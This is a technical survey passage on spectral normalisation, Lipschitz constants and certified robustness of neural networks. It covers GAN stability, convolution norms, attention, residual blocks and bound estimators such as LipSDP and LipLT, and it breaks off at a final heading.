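Miyato and colleagues suspected that orthonormal regularisation, which forces all singular values to 1, makes the discriminator use features that it ought to discard. With spectral normalisation, the discriminator had used fewer than 100 directions in its last convolutional layer. To test their suspicion, they widened that layer on STL-10, using the optimiser setting that suited orthonormal regularisation best. As the layer grew, the images got worse with orthonormal regularisation but not with spectral normalisation.

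The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because widening the layer also adds weights and makes the penalty harder to satisfy. It does show that they considered it an advantage to let the lower singular values vary. This is a disadvantage in a classifier that needs a robustness proof, because directions with small singular values also shrink the score differences that the proof depends on.

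### Why the cap steadies training

Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant limits its gradient with respect to the image. Training also uses gradients with respect to the weights, which a limit on the whole network does not control. For example, two single-weight layers in sequence, with weights 100 and 0.01, have an overall slope of 1, but the gradient with respect to the second weight is 100 times the input.

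Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, proved that capping every layer prevents extremely large gradients. The gradient for one layer's weights combines the layer's input with the signal that comes back from later layers. If no layer stretches anything and there are no biases, the input's length is at most ‖x‖, where x is the image, and the signal's length is at most 1. The gradient for each layer is then at most ‖x‖ in size, and the gradient for all L layers together is at most √L · ‖x‖. In a GAN that they trained on MNIST, normalisation kept every layer's gradient within the bound, whereas some layers had extremely large gradients throughout training without it.

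Lin and colleagues' account of vanishing gradients is less complete. LeCun initialisation, a classic way to set starting weights, keeps signals from fading or growing by giving each weight a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. Lin and colleagues showed that spectral normalisation holds the variance at or below a similar value, 1/max(m, n) for an m × n matrix of random weights. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values. There are at most min(m, n) singular values, each at most 1 after normalisation, so dividing their squared sum by the mn entries gives the limit.

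This upper limit on the average squared entry holds for any normalised matrix, trained or random, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay large enough. A rank-one 512 × 512 matrix with a norm of 1 has an average squared entry of 1/262,144, far below the limit of 1/512. Lin and colleagues also proved a lower limit, but only for random Gaussian weights, which describe the network at the start of training. For the rest of training they relied on measurements on CIFAR-10, which showed stable gradients. They acknowledge that other factors may contribute to the method's success.

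Experiments by Lin and colleagues also suggest that capping a layer's norm at exactly 1 has no special benefit for a GAN. Multiplying all the normalised weights by a tuned constant improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 31.4 to 29.3. The usual implementation computes the norm from a reshaped convolution kernel, which can understate how much the layer stretches its input. When they used the true norm instead, gradients vanished and the images got worse until they multiplied the weights by 1.75.

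Multiplying the normalised weights by a learned scale removes the layer's cap, but it can also help training. When Miyato and colleagues added this version to WGAN-GP, the inception score on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.68 to 7.20, while doing the same with weight normalisation lowered it to 6.36. The gradient penalty still limited the discriminator's sensitivity in these runs, so the results don't show that a GAN can do without any limit.

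In GAN training, the best Lipschitz constant for the discriminator is whichever gives the best images. Users normally discard the discriminator after training, so they would have little use for a proof about its sensitivity. Certifying a classifier, however, requires a valid upper bound on the constant, even if a looser norm trains better.

### Collapse despite normalisation

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained much larger GANs, known as BigGAN, with spectral normalisation in both networks. They raised the best inception score on ImageNet from 52.5 to 166.5, but their models still collapsed late in training, and they had to use versions saved before the collapse.

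"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" investigated training collapse by tracking the three largest singular values of every weight matrix before normalisation. In the generator, the largest singular value of a few layers grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. In the discriminator, it was noisy, grew more slowly and jumped at the collapse. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its largest singular value before the network uses it, so this growth can't have made any layer stretch its input more. Limiting the top singular values in the generator prevented the explosion but not the collapse.

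A strong gradient penalty on the discriminator kept training stable but lowered the inception score by 45%. Even the weakest penalty that prevented sudden collapse lowered it by 20%. Brock and colleagues concluded that controlling these singular values is necessary for stable training but not sufficient. They also found that the discriminator had memorised its training images. It classified over 98% of them correctly, but only 50 to 55% of unseen real images, which is no better than guessing.

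In *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained spectrally normalised GANs in 26 settings, varying batch size, network width and dataset, and examined all the singular values of the normalised discriminators. Ten suffered mode collapse, in which the generator's images lose quality and variety. In all ten, and in none of the others, many singular values fell close to zero while normalisation held the largest at 1. The collapsed GANs' discriminators thus had the concentrated spectra that the designers of spectral normalisation had criticised in weight normalisation. The gradient term that usually counteracts growth in the top direction was evidently too weak to prevent this.

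In one run, the image scores and the singular values both began to fall at around 20,000 updates, so we can't tell from the timing which caused the other. Liu and colleagues got better evidence by raising the lower singular values during training. In most settings they set the top half equal to the largest. None of the 26 settings collapsed, and inception scores rose by 13.9% on average. They report better results than spectral normalisation in every case, although in one CIFAR-10 setting the FID was worse, at 24.7 against 22.3. In the narrowest networks, the inception score was still only about 5 at best. *Qualitative Data Augmentation for Performance Prediction in VLSI circuits* (2023), which used GANs to generate circuit data, also found that this method worked better than spectral normalisation.

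Raising all the singular values to 1 was often too much. In the wider CIFAR-10 networks, it produced worse images than raising half of them. In one of these networks, the discriminator's scores for training and test images had diverged, a sign of overfitting. The 64-channel networks kept improving as Liu and colleagues raised more singular values, and the one whose scores they examined showed no overfitting.

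## Checking that the cap holds in real layers

Spectral normalisation holds a layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 only if it divides the weights by the true spectral norm of the layer's operation and no later step scales the output up again. GAN training tolerates errors in both, but they make a certified radius wrong, because the radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 1.05 but the radius is calculated using 1, the claimed radius is 5% too large, and an adversarial example may lie between the true radius and the claimed one.

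### Errors in the estimated norm

Miyato and colleagues tracked the norms of seven normalised convolutional layers while a discriminator trained on CIFAR-10. The norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, but those of the sixth and seventh layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training before settling near 1. Because power iteration underestimates the norm, such errors always leave a layer too sensitive, and they can compound in a certified classifier. Seven layers, each with a norm of 1.05, could together amplify a change in the input by a factor of 1.05⁷ ≈ 1.41.

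After training, the weights are fixed, so a tester can spend more time computing each norm. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, measured the benefit of extra iterations. They compared power iteration with their own method, Gram iteration, on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000.

| Method | Rounds | Mean relative error | Time (seconds) |
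|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | −3.3% | 0.001 |
| Power iteration | 100 | −0.14% | 0.010 |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −0.0002% | 0.104 |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +0.0007% | 0.002 |
| Gram iteration | 12 | below +0.000000001% | 0.002 |
| Full singular value decomposition | – | reference | 1.47 |

Power iteration took up to 5,000 rounds to converge fully in some runs. These runs started from a random vector, but spectral normalisation reuses its vector from one update to the next, so ten rounds here are not equivalent to ten training updates.

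Gram iteration errs on the safe side. It uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values, so it can never be smaller than the largest one. Multiplying the transpose of a matrix by the matrix itself squares every singular value, and after a few repetitions the largest one dominates the sum. The method then takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with the same number of square roots. Here it is for the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose spectral norm is 6.7082:

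| Squarings | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Estimate of σ₁ | True norm after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.708 and 2.236 | 7.071 | 7.071 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 45 and 5 | 45.28 | 6.729 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 2,025 and 25 | 2,025.15 | 6.7083 | 0.99998 |

If the user stops Gram iteration too early, the layer is slightly less sensitive than the cap allows, and a certificate based on the cap is still valid. The matrix entries grow very quickly, so an implementation has to rescale the matrix each round and correct for the rescaling at the end. Gram iteration also needs the whole matrix in memory, whereas power iteration only needs a way to multiply vectors by it.

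### Flaws in a published certifier

A bug in the code can produce false certificates even when the formula is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three such flaws in a certifier published by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson in 2021. That certifier estimates the norms of a classifier's layers by power iteration and uses them to decide which predictions are robust.

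The most damaging flaw was in the power iteration. Each round rescales a vector to length 1, and the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless when the length is near 1. But if a layer consists of a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one round turns a vector of length 1 into one of length 10⁻¹⁰, which is smaller than the added term. The vector then shrinks from round to round, and the code estimated the norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

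An attacker can make this error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with no robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network was no less sensitive than before. The certifier still reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. More rounds of power iteration would not have helped, because the fault was in the rescaling.

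The second flaw was in how the certifier compared scores. If all the classes had exactly the same score, it certified the prediction as robust at any radius, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 models. The third flaw was a rounding error. With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, the computed constant was 0, and the certifier certified every prediction.

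Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. Their version computes norms by Gram iteration in exact fractions and adds a proven allowance for the digits it drops. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, against 95.76% for the original certifier. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 46.12% and 46.42% at a radius of 0.141. The original was nearly right on networks nobody had tampered with, and Tobler and colleagues consider it good enough for training.

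Computing the constants in exact arithmetic took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, though each prediction afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The verified code handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers, whereas real networks round their results.

### Convolutions: the reshaped kernel and the real operation

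A convolution applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. The matrix that represents the same operation is usually too large to use. In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2021) give the example of a 7 × 7 kernel that turns the three colour channels of a 224 × 224 image into 64 channels. Its matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

Miyato and colleagues avoided this by flattening the kernel into a small matrix, with one row per output channel, and dividing the kernel by that matrix's norm. The flattened matrix describes how the layer acts on a single patch of the image. It doesn't account for the overlap between neighbouring patches, which lets a change to one pixel affect the output at several positions.

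A kernel with two weights shows the error. Let each output be 0.6 times one input plus 0.8 times the next, for a row of four inputs that wraps around from last to first. The flattened kernel is (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1, so spectral normalisation would leave it unchanged. But if all four inputs rise by 0.1, all four outputs rise by 0.14, so the layer stretches this change by a factor of 1.4.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) introduced an exact method for convolutions that wrap around in this way. It uses the fact that such a convolution does not mix waves of different frequencies, but only scales and shifts each one. The scaling factors are then the singular values. For a wave that advances by an angle θ from one input to the next, the factor here is

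|0.6 + 0.8e^(iθ)| = √(1 + 0.96 cos θ)

Four inputs allow four angles:

| θ | Example of the wave | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 90° | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| 180° | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 270° | (0, −1, 0, 1) | 1 |

An n × n image has n² frequencies. With several channels, the factor for each frequency becomes a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The convolution's singular values are those of all n² matrices combined, and the largest is its norm.

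#### How far off the flattened kernel can be

The error has a limit. Call the flattened kernel T and its height and width h and w. The output at one position is T times one patch, so its length is at most ‖T‖ times the length of the patch, where ‖T‖ is the spectral norm. Now add up the squares over all positions. If the kernel moves one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to at most hw patches, which gives

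‖output‖² ≤ ‖T‖² · hw · ‖input‖²

The true norm is therefore at most √(hw) · ‖T‖. It is also at least ‖T‖, because an input that is zero outside one patch can be stretched by that factor. After normalisation, a layer with a 3 × 3 kernel can have a norm anywhere from 1 to 3. A single-channel kernel with nine weights of ⅓ reaches the maximum, because its flattened norm is 1 but it triples a uniform increase in brightness.

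Singla and Feizi proved the √(hw) bound along with three others, which come from flattening the kernel differently. Each of the four is √(hw) times the norm of a small matrix, and any of them can be the smallest, so Singla and Feizi take the minimum. By their figures for ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, dividing each kernel by the norm of its flattened form would still leave the 3 × 3 layers they list with true norms between about 1.6 and 2.7, and the 7 × 7 first layer with a norm of 3.9.

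Miyato and colleagues noted that a convolution's norm depends on stride and padding, but said it would differ only by a fixed constant. The ResNet-18 figures show that no single correction factor fits every layer, even among kernels of the same size. The norms near 1 that Miyato and colleagues reported for their discriminator are presumably norms of flattened kernels, so the layers themselves were probably more sensitive than those values suggest.

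Delattre and colleagues compared several ways of computing the norm, again on ResNet-18. The table shows four of the network's layers and adds the norm of the flattened kernel, which for 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 kernels follows from Singla and Feizi's figures.

| Layer | Flattened kernel | Power iteration, zero padding | Gram iteration, wrap-around | Singla and Feizi's bound | Toeplitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
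| 7 × 7, 3 to 64 channels | 4.13 | 15.91 | 15.91 | 28.89 | 22.25 |
| 3 × 3, 128 to 128 channels | 2.28 | 4.41 | 4.39 | 6.78 | 21.93 |
| 1 × 1, 256 to 512 channels | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 11.87 |
| 3 × 3, 512 to 512 channels | 2.75 | 7.43 | 7.48 | 7.60 | 57.33 |

The last column is a bound that Araujo and colleagues derived in 2021 from the theory of Toeplitz matrices, whose entries are constant along each diagonal. It has a closed formula and takes well under a millisecond to compute for most layers. According to Delattre and colleagues, it is precise only if the layer has a single input or output channel. Here it overestimates the last layer's norm almost eightfold. Dividing the layer's weights by this overestimate would keep the layer within the cap but also shrink its useful signal by the same factor.

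For the 1 × 1 layer, Delattre and colleagues computed Singla and Feizi's upper bound as 2.03, which is below the true norm of about 2.05. The theorem is correct, and the bound is exact for a 1 × 1 kernel, but they computed it with 50 rounds of power iteration, which stopped before converging. A proven bound is guaranteed to hold in practice only if the method used to compute it can't underestimate it.

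Gram iteration on the Fourier method's small matrices gave almost the same values as a full decomposition, but took 1 to 2 milliseconds per layer instead of 3 to 18 seconds. When every singular value is needed, *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) provides a method whose computation grows only linearly with the size of the problem.

#### Stride and padding

The stride is the number of pixels by which the kernel moves between outputs. A larger stride skips outputs, which can lower the norm but never raise it. With a stride of 2, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) covers separate pairs of inputs, so the norm is exactly 1. With a k × k kernel and stride s, each pixel is in at most ⌈k/s⌉² patches, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so the factor √(hw) drops to ⌈k/s⌉. The 2018 discriminator combined 3 × 3 kernels at stride 1 with 4 × 4 kernels at stride 2, so its layers could have norms up to 3 and 2 times the stated values,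 respectively.

The Fourier method as described here needs a stride of 1. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that no practical algorithm is known for listing all the singular values at larger strides, and uses power iteration to find the largest and smallest.

Most image classifiers surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping around at the edges. For the two-weight kernel and four inputs, zero padding lowers the norm from 1.40 to 1.31. With more inputs, the edges matter less and the norm approaches 1.40. Because the two cases are close for large inputs, *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) computes the singular values for zero padding by adjusting those for wrap-around.

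The wrap-around norm can be smaller than the zero-padding norm, because the Fourier method checks only n frequencies in each direction and the peak may fall between them. In the second row of the table above, the norm is 4.41 with zero padding and 4.39 with wrap-around. A strict certificate for a zero-padded network has to allow for this small difference. The patch argument avoids the problem because it holds for both kinds of padding.

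### Normalisation layers and pooling

Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's average from it, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale γ. After training it uses stored averages and variances, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed number. Delattre and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as the largest value of

|γ| / √(variance + ε)

over all features, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They remark that researchers rarely include it when they compute the constant of a whole network.

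This omission matters because batch normalisation can cancel spectral normalisation completely. Suppose the two inputs to W are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 0.05. Without spectral normalisation, the outputs have variances of 0.45 and 2.05, and batch normalisation with γ = 1 divides them by their standard deviations, 0.67 and 1.43. The combined layer has a norm of 5.70. Spectral normalisation makes both the outputs and their standard deviations 6.708 times smaller. Batch normalisation then divides by these smaller standard deviations, so apart from the effect of ε, it produces the same output and the combined norm is still 5.70.

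One fix is to multiply each row of the matrix by its batch normalisation factor and measure the norm of the merged matrix. The other is to leave batch normalisation out, as Miyato and colleagues did in the residual blocks of their discriminator.

Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on every convolution whose norm exceeded 1. All the norms ended at 1, and test accuracy was 93.5%, against 93.3% without the penalty. But ResNet-18 normally has batch normalisation after each convolution, which can restore the scale that the penalty removes. The result suggests that precisely controlling the convolutions' norms doesn't reduce accuracy in such a network, but it doesn't show that the network became less sensitive.

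Layer normalisation standardises the features of each input separately, so its scaling depends on the input and can't be merged into the matrix in advance. With all its learned scales at 1, its Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, which is about 316 for a common choice of ε, 0.00001. Inputs with almost equal features come close to this limit. For example, layer normalisation turns (0.001, −0.001) into (0.30, −0.30) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−0.30, 0.30), so it stretches the difference between them about 300 times. Without ε, there would be no finite constant. Raising ε to 1 brings the constant down to 1, but the layer then hardly standardises small features. Subtracting the average without dividing is also 1-Lipschitz.

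Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window of the image, can also enlarge a change if the windows overlap. With 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 2, one pixel can be the largest value in four windows. Changing that pixel can then change four outputs by the same amount, which makes the output change twice as long in ℓ2 norm as the input change. Delattre and colleagues use a formula that gives a factor of 4 here, which is safe but twice as large as necessary. With 2 × 2 windows and a stride of 2, the windows don't overlap and the factor is 1.

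### Attention

Brau and colleagues name attention as the exception among standard layers, nearly all of which have some finite Lipschitz constant. Attention is the central operation of transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer represents its input as a series of vectors, called tokens, and attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The usual version, dot-product attention, computes these weights in three steps:

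1. It multiplies each token by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix.
2. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query and the other's key.
3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using exponentials, and averages the values with these weights.

Spectral normalisation can cap all three matrices, but the scores multiply tokens by each other, so the layer's sensitivity grows with the tokens themselves. Take two tokens that are single numbers, x₁ and x₂, and set all three matrices to 1. The output for the first token is

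y₁ = (1 − p)x₁ + px₂, with p = 1/(1 + e^(x₁² − x₁x₂))

When x₁ is 0, p is ½ and the slope of y₁ with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4. If x₂ is 10, the slope is 25.5, and raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 moves y₁ from 5 to 7.32. If x₂ is 100, the slope is about 2,500. Because x₂ can be as large as we like, no finite constant bounds the slope for all inputs, even though every matrix has a norm of 1.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) lists spectral normalisation as a method that constrains weights and Lipschitz-continuous transformers as a method that changes the architecture. The example above shows why the architecture has to change.

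One such change is to limit the size of the tokens. If both numbers stay between −1 and 1, the slope is bounded but can still exceed 1. It is 1.51 at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, for instance, so the layer would need a further division to be 1-Lipschitz. Clipping is a 1-Lipschitz way to keep the numbers in this range, whereas layer normalisation would introduce a large Lipschitz constant of its own.

Another change is to score tokens by minus the squared distance between them instead of by their dot product. A distant token then gets almost no attention weight, so it can no longer magnify a small change. With two single-number tokens and all learned weights equal to 1, the whole layer has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.60, however large the tokens are. But the constant depends on the input length. If 1,000 tokens sit together about 2.6 away from the first one, they outweigh it by sheer number as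 soon as it moves towards them, and the slope of its output rises to about 4. A certificate for such a layer must therefore include a maximum input length.

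## From capped layers to a bound on the whole network

Spectral normalisation caps one layer at a time, but a certificate needs the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, from the pixels to the class scores. Suppose that a layer f has the constant K and the next layer, g, has the constant L. For any two inputs,

‖g(f(x′)) − g(f(x))‖ ≤ L · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · K · ‖x′ − x‖

The same step works for each further layer, so the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, which is called the product bound. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the whole chain is too, however long it is. Without a cap, the bound can grow exponentially with depth, as *Parseval Networks* points out. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024.

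Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit the first such bound to Szegedy and colleagues, who listed bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers and its three fully connected layers. The fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplying all eight values gives about 790,000, even without AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers. That bound would allow an image change of length 0.001 to move the scores by up to 790, so it rules out practically nothing.

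### Residual connections

Many image classifiers are not simple chains. They contain residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a short stack of layers and the added x is a shortcut around them. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. If g has the constant L, then

‖(x′ + g(x′)) − (x + g(x))‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ (1 + L) · ‖x′ − x‖

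Normalising every layer inside g caps L at 1, which gives the block a bound of 2. Twenty such blocks in a row have a bound of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. A network can therefore lack a useful bound even when every weight matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1.

Whether the network is that sensitive depends on g. If g(x) = ReLU(x), each block doubles every positive number, so 20 blocks multiply it by 2²⁰. If g(x) = −ReLU(x), each block turns positive numbers into zero and leaves negative numbers unchanged, so a stack of any number of blocks is 1-Lipschitz. The sum rule gives the same bound in both cases because it uses only the Lipschitz constant of g.

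Averaging the two branches instead of adding them gives the block (x + g(x))/2 a Lipschitz constant of at most (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and a sequence of 20 such blocks has the same bound. But averaging also halves the signal on the shortcut, which is meant to carry signals through deep networks undiminished. If a change in the input does not affect the output of g in any block, 20 averaged blocks shrink that change by a factor of about a million.

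Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, describe a residual block that avoids this, the convex potential layer. It computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · W ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

and is 1-Lipschitz for any W and b. With a single number, W = 1 and b = 0, it becomes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, which never stretches a distance and fully preserves any change that doesn't cross zero. The sum rule would give this block a bound of 3.

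### Why the product overestimates

Suppose a network has two layers without biases or activations. Layer A keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1. Layer B multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and keeps the second. Both matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. Together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1. If we repeat the pair ten times, the bound is still 1 but the true constant is 10⁻¹⁰.

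The product bound is exact only if each layer's most stretched output direction lines up, after the activation, with the next layer's most sensitive input direction. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the overlap between these directions when both are random. In a wide layer, two random directions are almost perpendicular, but the activation can increase their overlap by switching off the units whose contributions cancel the others. Even with the best choice of units, the overlap tends to 1/π ≈ 0.32 as the layer gets wider.

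If each layer's other singular values are negligible, every activation therefore makes the product bound too large by a factor of about π. For five layers with four activations between them, the factor is about π⁴ ≈ 97. Scaman and Virmaux treat this as the most that accounting for alignment can improve the bound. The improvement is smaller if training aligns successive layers or if the lower singular values are close to the largest.

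#### Units that are never on together

Activations can also keep the worst directions of successive layers from being active at the same time. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(−x + b)

Both of its weight matrices have a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. With b = 1, both units are on between −1 and 1, and f has a slope of 2 there. With b = −1, the first unit is on only above 1 and the second only below −1, so the slope never exceeds 1.

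An estimator that ignores biases has to return at least 2 for both versions. Huster and colleagues found the same weakness in a method that bounds two layers jointly, using an example in which two hidden units cannot both be on. Kuang and colleagues proved that the problem can grow with the width of the layer. Changing only the biases can move the true constant anywhere from 0 to a value proportional to the width, while the product bound stays the same.

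A deeper network can even produce the same output for every input. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, one unit computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the next computes ReLU(−1000y). The second unit always outputs zero because y is never negative, but the product bound is a million.

#### Rescaled units

One source of looseness in the product bound is easy to remove. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network computes the same function, but the norms of the two matrices can change, and the product bound with them. Suppose a network applies A = diag(1, 0.1), then a ReLU, then B = diag(0.1, 1). Multiplying the second unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 turns A into the identity and B into diag(0.1, 0.1). The product bound drops from 1 to 0.1, which is the network's true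 Lipschitz constant.

Rescaling the layers can also make the bound worse. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. Anyone computing a product bound can therefore first search for scales that make it smaller, without changing the network's predictions.

### Exact computation and tighter estimators

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do it for every such network in polynomial time. The problem is hard because each hidden unit is on or off, every combination gives a different matrix, and the largest stretch may occur in any of them. According to *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), checking every combination takes a number of steps exponential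 in the number of neurons. For 100 neurons, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

Researchers have therefore looked for upper bounds that are tighter than the product but still practical to compute. Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers, searches for the worst on-off pattern within each pair and multiplies the results. It accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers but picks each pair's pattern independently.

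Other estimators use a property of ReLU that the product bound ignores. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the product bound would be the same for any 1-Lipschitz activation. But when the input of a ReLU unit rises by t, its output rises by something between 0 and t and never falls. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which writes this as an inequality for every unit:

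(change in output) · (change in output − change in input) ≤ 0

LipSDP then finds the smallest constant it can derive from these inequalities by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that constrains the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues. The matrix grows with the network, which makes the method slow. In the 2019 experiments, deep networks were split into five-layer pieces and the pieces' bounds were multiplied, which brings back some of the product bound's looseness at every cut.

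Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the one large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which saves time in deep networks and loses no accuracy. ECLipsE, a later relative, works through the network layer by layer. Kuang and colleagues compared it with the product bound on a three-layer ReLU network, 100 units wide, trained on MNIST:

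| Method | Upper bound | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound after rescaling the units | 21.94 | 0:31 |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4:46 |

Rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE.

Depth remains an obstacle for several of these methods. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared estimators on small, randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs. SeqLip failed to return a result for networks with as few as five layers. LipSDP was reasonably accurate, but the computation it required grew quickly with network size. A simplified version of ECLipsE, which uses a closed-form formula at each layer, ran almost instantly.

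#### LipLT

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, wanted a bound fast enough to recompute throughout training. Their method, LipLT, splits ReLU into a linear half and a remainder:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The linear half can merge with the rest of the layer before anyone takes a norm, and the remainder has a constant of only ½. For a residual layer Hx + G ReLU(Wx), this gives the bound

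‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖ · ‖W‖

whereas the sum and product rules give ‖H‖ + ‖G‖ · ‖W‖. On the one-number blocks from above, LipLT is exact:

| Block | Sum rule | LipLT | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + ReLU(x) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x − ReLU(x) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x − 2 ReLU(x) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

LipLT does less well with misaligned layers. For A and B with a ReLU between them, H is zero and the bound is ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 1 = 0.55. This is closer to the true value of 0.1 than the product bound of 1, but it is still 5.5 times the true value. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that LipLT is never worse than the product bound. They describe it as less accurate than LipSDP but usable on much larger networks, and as needing about as much computation in practice as the product bound.

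### Measured gaps in trained networks

To tell how loose an upper bound is, one also needs a lower estimate. The usual way to get one is to measure the network's steepest slope at many inputs and take the largest value. The true constant can't be smaller than that value, but it can be larger if a steeper point lies between the samples.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tested how much such sampling misses. They trained a ReLU classifier on points in a plane, where they could cover the whole input region with a million samples. The largest slope was 135.8 at the training points and only 144.2 across the dense sample, compared with a product bound of 389.1.

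Scaman and Virmaux used a grid search on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. On convolutional networks for MNIST, where a grid search is impossible, they used simulated annealing, a random search that probably finds a value below the true maximum.

| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
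| Convolutional, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

When the number of fully connected layers increases from 4 to 10, the measured sensitivity rises less than threefold, while the product bound rises almost 600-fold. SeqLip gives a tighter bound, but at 10 layers that bound is still about 144 times the lower estimate.

The gap is far wider in large image classifiers. For ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found about 40 orders of magnitude between the product bound and the steepest slope they measured. The bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. To check whether their samples had missed much steeper regions, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes in a smaller network, ResNet18, and measured the slopes at blends of these images. The slopes increased by less than a factor of two. Near real images, the steepest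 measured slope is therefore probably much closer to the true maximum than the product bound is, but it can't be used to certify robustness.

For GoogLeNet, another classifier, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a layer-wise bound of 9.67 × 10¹², while the largest ratio of output change to input change among its samples was 0.048. Unlike the steepest slope at a point, this sampled ratio can easily miss the worst direction, so some of the gap may arise because 0.048 is too low.

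The networks with very large gaps between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant had no cap on their layers. Spectral normalisation sets the product bound for a chain of layers to 1, so if the bound is loose, the true constant is below 1.

### Two costs of a loose bound

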